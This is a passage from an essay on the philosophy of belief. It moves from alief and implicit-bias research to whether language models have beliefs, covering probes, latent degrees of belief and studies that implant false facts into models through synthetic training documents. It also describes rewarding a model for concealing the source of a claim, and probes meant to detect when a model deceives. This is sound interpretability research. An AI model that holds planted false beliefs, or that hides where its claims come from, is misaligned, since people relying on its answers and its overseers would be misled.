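The disagreement is also partly about how to use the word "belief". Schwitzgebel sincerely judges that his family matters more than his work, but he leaves for work early and comes home late. He worries that if sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could be too easily satisfied with themselves. Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have suggested that someone like Juliet will be more willing to change if others first grant that she believes in equality. Marley-Payne answers that the victims of such bias might fight it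 more effectively by calling it a belief. These are reasons to prefer one way of speaking to another, and they don't help predict what Juliet will do.

### Experiments on implicit attitudes

Psychologists have investigated whether biases like Juliet's respond to reasons. Many use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort faces and words as quickly as they can. In one part they press the same key for black faces and pleasant words, and in another they press the same key for white faces and pleasant words. If someone is slower in the first part, psychologists say she has an implicit preference for white people.

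If these preferences are aliefs, they should change with repeated experience rather than with reasons. Marley-Payne cites Dasgupta and Greenwald (2001), who found that people showed less implicit bias after seeing admired black people and disliked white people, and Shook and Fazio (2008), who found that white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. Marley-Payne takes such experience to be evidence against a stereotype. But a likeable roommate gives a student both a reason to change his mind and months of pleasant associations, so these results do not show which of the two reduced the bias.

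In some experiments, verbal information alone changed people's implicit evaluations. In 2015 Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson had people read about a man who broke into two houses and took precious things from them. Their implicit evaluations of him were negative. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children, which changed the meaning of what they had read, and their implicit evaluations became positive. In 2017 Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji reported six experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Some participants repeatedly saw members of one group paired with pleasant pictures and members of another with unpleasant ones, while others only read that such pairings would occur. Reading the statement changed scores on the Implicit Association Test at least as much as seeing the pairings did.

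Long-standing racial attitudes may be harder to change. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures for reducing implicit racial preferences on more than 6,000 participants. All nine reduced the preferences immediately, but none had any effect several hours to several days later. So implicit attitudes can respond to reasons, which counts against Gendler's sharp contrast, but the response may not last as long as a change of belief usually does.

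Implicit measures predict behaviour only weakly. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. They used participants' scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) together with their stated attitudes to predict how participants treated members of other groups. The standardised coefficients were 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for stated attitudes, where 0 would mean that a measure added nothing to the prediction. In the same year, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change implicit measures, and found no evidence that changes in people's scores led to changes in their behaviour.

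These results show that an IAT score is not enough to identify someone like Juliet. They don't show that no such people exist, since a test lasting a few minutes may measure attitudes badly. They don't support intellectualism either, because what people said about their attitudes predicted their behavior just as weakly.

Neil Levy uses experimental findings to argue that implicit attitudes are neither beliefs nor mere associations. They have contents that a sentence could express and they enter into some inferences, but too few to count as beliefs, so he calls them "patchy endorsements". Marley-Payne answers that the beliefs people report are patchy as well. He adds that a biased employer who reacts to the name on a CV seems to draw on background beliefs about which names are typical of which race.

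### How many kinds of state to posit

Thompson warns against introducing a new kind of mental state whenever people behave in puzzling ways. Philosophers already distinguish acts of judgement, beliefs that people can report readily, those they can report only in some contexts, and subdoxastic states. These categories are enough to describe Juliet, who may judge that the races are equal while having a standing belief that they are not, or may believe that they are equal while subdoxastic states cause her biased behaviour. Thompson argues that Gendler has not shown that both descriptions fail, and that she has trouble saying what makes alief different, since responsiveness to evidence and inferential integration come in degrees. Aliefs would be mere reflexes if they did not respond to evidence at all, but they start to resemble beliefs if they respond to some extent.

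He also thinks that one new state would lead to others. Gendler says that alief develops before belief, so it ought to help explain how infants understand other people. But some experiments suggest that infants expect people to act on false beliefs, whereas Gendler says that aliefs are insensitive to the possibility that appearances mislead. Explaining the infants' expectations might therefore require a further state, "celief", and then perhaps "delief" for delusions. This example is weaker than it was in 2016 because several infant experiments have failed to replicate. Still, it is reasonable to ask anyone who proposes a new state to show first that the existing ones are not enough.

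Thompson's two descriptions give opposite answers about what Juliet believes, so his warning does not settle the question. To choose between them, we need to know how widely she uses the information behind her bias. That information affects what she expects of students, job applicants, cashiers and custodians, a much wider range of uses than subdoxastic states normally have. This favours the description in which she has a standing belief that the races are unequal, or at least something close to one.

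Crane and Farkas also see no need for alief. Fear explains why the skywalk visitor trembles, and disgust explains why people refuse the fudge. Unsurprisingly, either feeling can persist in someone who knows there is no danger. They also deny that the unconscious mind consists of separate beliefs, desires and preferences. They compare it to a swamp, in which roots, weeds and rubbish are tangled together with no clear boundaries between them. When we say that Juliet believes one thing and prefers another, we are giving a simplified model of her many connected dispositions. Different models may fit these dispositions equally well, and then there may be no fact about which is correct.

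On this view, a sincere report may help create the belief it expresses. Crane and Farkas imagine Sally, who knows how farmers treat dairy cows but buys milk for her children. She sometimes chooses a brand that claims to treat its animals well, but doesn't look into the details. If someone asks her whether it is wrong to buy milk, she may think it over and say yes. There may be no fact about whether she has discovered what she already believed or has just made up her mind. Once she has made the judgement, she will normally be more disposed to act on it. Crane and Farkas accept that in other cases a person is clearly recalling an old belief or clearly forming a new one.

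Their view suits Sally better than Ben. Ben does not want to see a closed bridge, and his desire to get to work is fairly easy to separate from the mistaken assumption that takes him the wrong way. Crane and Farkas also say that it matters in practice whether a prejudiced person is acting on a belief or a preference, because evidence and argument are the way to change a belief but may do little to change a preference. This advice is useful only when there is a fact about which of the two is causing the behaviour.

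## What a language model's answers and activations show about its beliefs

A dog acts on information that it cannot report. A language model presents nearly the opposite problem. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, and it will assert almost anything if the prompt calls for it. It will write a flat-earther's speech on request, for example. When a cooperative adult says that p, we can usually conclude that she believes it, but a model's saying that p is much weaker evidence of belief.

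A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its many layers of computation represent the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Developers first adjust the network's weights so that it predicts real texts better, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training directly rewards the model for saying what it believes, if it believes anything.

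Some critics conclude that a language model cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them have descendants. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text, but whether any model does so is an empirical question.

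Ramsey's method of working out people's beliefs from their bets is hard to apply to language models. An investigator can also pay people for accurate forecasts. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who reports a confidence of x in p might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if p is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is 0.7 and she says so, she can expect 79 cents on average. If she claims to be certain, she can expect only 70 cents, so she does better by reporting her real confidence. But a model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein added in 2024 that models only produce text and do no long-term planning. This is less true now that developers use models as agents that operate software, but the problem with payment remains.

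### Four standards for an internal state

Researchers who study language models have one advantage over psychologists. They can record every activation, change any of them, and run the same conversation again from the same starting point. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information from the activations. For instance, they might give a model many true and false sentences and train a probe to tell which were true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state found in this way is belief-like:

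- Accuracy: the state is right about most of the things we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations and treats sentences with the same meaning alike.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model uses it, as one uses a belief, in working out what to write.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy matters because we credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences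 like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which shows that they had not simply learned to detect truth.

We can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing which of them are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without telling them which sentences were true. But coherence is too weak a test by itself, because a probe could track what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent as the truth.

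Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four standards. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a model seemed to represent truth differently in affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein take this as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that they include the standard partly because a uniform state is easier for researchers to find and read, and they would allow that a model had beliefs in some sense even if it tracked truth differently for each subject. This seems right, since nobody would deny that Cynthia has beliefs about both beer and arithmetic if it turned out that her brain stored them differently.

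Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing it and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers could alter the activations that supposedly mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, so that the activations mark it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

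Two of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, coherence and use, cover part of what Stich meant by inferential integration. None of the four requires a model to be able to report its beliefs, so a state could meet them all even if the model denied the state's content whenever anyone asked. Herrmann and Levinstein want to allow for this, because one reason to look for a model's beliefs is to find out when it is deceiving people.

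### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a model's answers fit together as a believer's would, without examining the model's activations. If a model has some degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that should affect the probability it states, whether it recommends screening and which bets it accepts. They represent this degree of belief as a number z between 0 and 1, which they infer from some of the model's answers and use to predict the others. Interpretationists look for this kind of evidence.

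Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the model receives a patient's details from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to expose hidden enemies, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

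Three of the questions ask how likely something is. The model answers one with a number, one on a five-point scale and one by choosing a range. Another asks for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision under stated conditions. Four of these give a minimum probability for acting, four offer a bet, and four state how much worse it is to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm. Each condition in one group has an equivalent in the other two. For example, a 20% threshold is the break-even probability both for a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 and for a decision in which a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

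For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder use this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)), which is 0 when x is one half, negative below that and positive above it. For each question, α and β are estimated from a set of training cases. β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose α = 3 and β = 3 (invented values) when the question is whether to screen a patient.

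- If z = 0.1, then logit(z) is about −2.2. The right-hand side is about −3.6, and the model recommends screening about 3% of the time.
- If z = 0.5, then logit(z) is 0. The right-hand side is 3, and the model recommends screening about 95% of the time.
- The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −1, which means that z is about 0.27.

If α and β were both 0.3, the halfway point would still be 0.27, but the model would recommend screening 41% of the time at z = 0.1 and 57% of the time at z = 0.5. We could then infer very little about its decision from its degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder found that weak models tended to behave more like this, while strong ones came closer to a sharp threshold.

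One can also use the formula to infer z from a decision. In a simplified case, α and β are still 3 and z is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the model recommends screening, the chance that z is 0.5 rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.03), or about 97%. The best prediction of the probability the model would state rises from 0.30 to about 0.49. Smolin and Wilder make this inference from many answers at once and allow z to take any value between 0 and 1.

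The predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models but were much less accurate for weak ones. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on kinds of decision and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. This matters because a flexible enough formula could fit almost any set of answers after the fact.

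Weaker models also made inconsistent decisions when the same choice was worded differently. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief, since their answers still vary with z, but do not turn z into a probability and apply the stated rule to it. The strongest models came much closer to doing this.

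The model's stated probability was a good measure of z. For the best models, this one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other available answers. So when a capable model is asked a neutral question about how likely something is, its answer can be good evidence of what it will decide, unlike a speech it writes on request.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A medical calculator might combine a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into one score, then display it as a percentage, a recommendation about screening and advice about bets. That single score would predict every display perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believed anything. Block's lookup table could also pass the test, if its programmers had been consistent.

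An interpretationist can answer that the calculator does only one thing. The same language model shows this pattern with patients, werewolves and experiments, and it adjusts its decisions when the stakes or odds change. Evans similarly required that a belief be able to serve many different projects. This range is a good reason to distinguish the model from the calculator, but all the model's "decisions" are themselves statements. Each prompt also includes an instruction to give reasoning before the decision, so the model may often write down an estimate and then apply the rule it has been given.

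The results therefore show that much of what a capable model says about a case is consistent, but not that the model would act accordingly outside the questionnaire. Juliet, too, might answer 16 questions about race and intelligence consistently and yet grade her students unfairly. A sceptic can accept that z predicts a model's answers and still ask for evidence from other kinds of behaviour.

### The network, the conversation or the persona

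If z does measure a belief, we need to know what has it. It might be the network, whose weights normally stay the same across conversations. It might be what Smolin and Wilder call an instance, the network plus the text of one conversation. Other philosophers have considered the persona, a character the network can take on in many conversations. Suppose one user asks a model to play a flat-earther while another asks it for help with geography homework. If the network is the believer, it is either insincere with one of them or inconsistent, but if each instance has its own beliefs, there may be no conflict.

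Smolin and Wilder compared the network with the instance by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five times about each of 30 cases in each domain. The reasoning differed each time because models generate text partly at random. After each piece of reasoning, the researchers asked for a probability five times. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers that shared a piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better.

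This suggests that the network does not always have a settled degree of belief before it reasons. In many of these cases, it may have only what Audi called a disposition to believe, which becomes a belief once the model has reasoned in a certain way. It seems more natural to say that the network itself believes that Paris is in France, since it will assert this in almost any ordinary conversation.

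One could extend the experiment to personas by asking the same model the 16 questions twice, first as a cautious doctor and then as a reckless one. If the same z predicted both sets of answers and only the threshold for action differed, the simplest explanation would be that one believer was playing two parts. If predicting the answers also required different values of z, that would be some reason to ascribe different beliefs to the two doctors. It would not be conclusive, because an actor can also give a consistent performance.

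### A model that always answers yes

The experiments so far used a model's answers as evidence for its beliefs. Sometimes the activations carry a great deal of information even though the answers carry none. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They took 600 valid conclusions and made an invalid version of each by changing one thing, such as adding "not" or swapping two names. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right half the time.

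They then trained a probe on the model's activations. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and they tested the probe on each structure after training it on the other 29. The probe scored 0.96, which means it would rank a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, whereas random guessing would score 0.5.

Most of the information about which conclusions were valid had reached the last step before the model's answer, so it would be misleading to say that the model knew the answers but could not express them. A model gives each possible next token a score, and here it would answer YES whenever YES scored higher than NO. The YES score minus the NO score ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. But this difference was positive for every conclusion, so the cutoff of zero was too low and the model always answered YES.

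Villuri and colleagues corrected this by counting a difference as a YES only if it exceeded a threshold they set using the other structures, instead of whenever it was positive. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by almost the same amount. The examples hardly changed how well the scores ranked the conclusions, but they shifted the scores so that about half fell on each side of zero.

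The worked examples bring the model close to reporting in the intermediate sense, assent after help. They seem to have taught the model little about which arguments were valid, and mainly to have helped it say what it could already distinguish. A state that doesn't affect a model's answers to one prompt may therefore affect them after a small change to the prompt, so researchers should try several prompts before concluding that the model cannot report something.

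When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations:

| | Output scores distinguish valid from invalid | A probe distinguishes valid from invalid | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Intervening on the activations |
| Absent | No | No | Nothing that only reads out existing information |

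"Concealed" means that information in the activations does not reach the scores for YES and NO. It does not imply that the model intends to hide anything. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealment, since the probe did somewhat better than the scores. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gap between the probe and the scores was only about 0.01.

To check that the method did not find hidden information everywhere, they also described an ant moving around a grid and asked the small model whether the ant ended at a certain point. With four to six moves, the output scores were 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no hidden information to find. With two or three moves, the output scores were 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model seems to have worked out something about the shorter paths that did not show in its answers.

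Some failures had causes other than a misplaced threshold. When it could answer freely, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. And when the labels were "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion model's scores sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. It could distinguish the two kinds of argument but had swapped the labels. If a person did this, we would say they had misunderstood the instructions, not that they had a mistaken belief about logic.

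### Why information in a model may not be used

A probe may find information that plays no part in what a model does. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes only establish correlations, and the largest model they probed had 8 billion parameters. A probe could often identify invalid conclusions even when the model had not seen the premises. It scored 0.82 without them, so much of what it detected was how plausible a sentence sounded by itself. When the researchers made the invalid conclusion by swapping the roles of the things it mentioned, the score fell to 0.59 without the premises but was 0.92 with them. In those cases, at least, the activations did carry information about whether the conclusion followed.

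A probe's success can also reflect information that is visible in the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a simple classifier using only features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which anyone could recognize without looking at activations.

Some researchers have looked for separate states behind what a model registers and what it says. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models mathematical problems, many of which were unsolvable because they lacked information or contained a contradiction. The models often made up solutions to these. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a problem was unsolvable and another to detect whether the model would call it unsolvable. The two probes relied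 on different patterns in the activations, and hinting that a problem might be unsolvable mainly affected the second pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a strong hint changed only the second probe's output in 55% of cases and only the first probe's output in 8%.

Xiros and colleagues trained the first probe on whether each problem was actually unsolvable, which may differ from what the model believed. The probe was also only moderately accurate for several models. A feature that tends to accompany missing information, such as unusual wording, might produce such a result even if the model had no belief that the problem was unsolvable. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models knew the problems were unsolvable and that the hint led them to say so.

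The comparison between a probe and a verbal answer can also be unequal. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models register when a request requires outside information, further processing, or a change to something in the world, such as a booking. Probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests before the models had begun to answer. The models did substantially worse when they had to classify the requests in words. However, the probes had learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had only four examples. A model might register that it needs to look something up without grasping the researchers' category.

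Interventions provide better evidence that a model uses the information in its activations. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting information, such as a claim that an encyclopedia names New York as the capital of France. While a model reasoned about the question, they measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations. Whichever was easier to decode predicted the final answer. Strengthening the representation of one city steered the answer towards it 66.7% to 85.4% of the time.

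This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use better than a probe alone does. But representing New York is not the same as believing that it is the capital of France, since someone who firmly denies the claim also has to think of New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average their measure over the whole reasoning so that a brief representation counts for little. Even so, a model might keep representing New York because it was preparing to give the answer that the prompt demanded. Changing what it was preparing to say would then change the answer without changing any belief about France.

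Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, found that an answer a model withheld could generally still be decoded from its activations, unlike an answer that training had removed. Stich's exception for blocked access relies on this kind of difference.

### Facts implanted by training

If a model can acquire beliefs from training, researchers can give it a false one and directly test its inferential integration, because they know what the belief is and when the model acquired it. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a report about a golfer. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

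They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the supposed fact in the prompt. The second edited the weights associated with that fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

In one case, the false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for the temperature, and also had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they get. For the false claim to affect the estimate, the model had to combine it with other information about ovens and costs. A subdoxastic state of the kind that registers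 retinal displacement would not be available for this sort of inference.

Both the prompted and the document-trained models generally used the false claims in such tasks, although less reliably when the claims were absurd. Editing the weights worked poorly. So the implanted information passes a fair test of inferential integration, but this is not enough to make it a belief, because a person can also reason from something she merely supposes. A novelist whose story is set in a world without the moon can work out what happens to the tides without believing that there is no moon.

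The novelist's supposition differs from a belief because she drops it when someone asks what she really thinks. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained ones usually kept it unless it was absurd, and some argued back. This suggests that the prompted models, more than the document-trained ones, were treating the claim as the novelist treats her story.

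Persistence under challenge is useful evidence here, but it should not be a general requirement for belief. A person who believes that a shop closes at six may change her mind as soon as a friend says it closes at five, but she still believed it closed at six before then. Challenging the prompted models is informative because it brings back an answer they already had available from their earlier training.

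After training, the model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. This resembles Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel could say that the model neither fully believes the law nor simply fails to believe it. This description seems more informative than choosing one of the two tasks as the test of what the model really believes, provided we also say in which tasks it uses the law and in which it rejects it.

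Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on models' activations for ordinary true and false statements. These probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, in both prompted and document-trained models. They then trained stricter probes on a model with some implanted falsehoods and some implanted truths, and these identified most of the falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. This does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes identified. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been responding to that.

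Training a model separately for each false claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a marked statement of the claim before each document. They then put a new claim in the same marked place in the prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

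The condition about sources is stricter than the ordinary idea of belief, since a traveller may believe that the museum closes on Mondays and readily say that she read it in a guidebook. But Sutradhar and Roger have a good reason for the condition, because a model that cites its prompt may only be following instructions. By the same measure, the new model was still less firm when challenged than models trained on one claim at a time.

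They tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on a claim without naming the source in its answer or its written reasoning. The rate rose further on several tests. However, they point out that training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. The model's silence about the prompt had been some evidence that it was treating the claim as its own knowledge, but after this training it might be silent only because silence had been rewarded.

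Sutradhar and Roger therefore also examined the activations, which did not affect the reward. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal state disposes a model to say. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained models, they came up about as rarely as with true claims. This is better evidence than the models' silence, and it is consistent with the models taking the claims to be true. It is also consistent with their having become absorbed in a fiction, since a novelist writing about her moonless world need not keep thinking that it is false.
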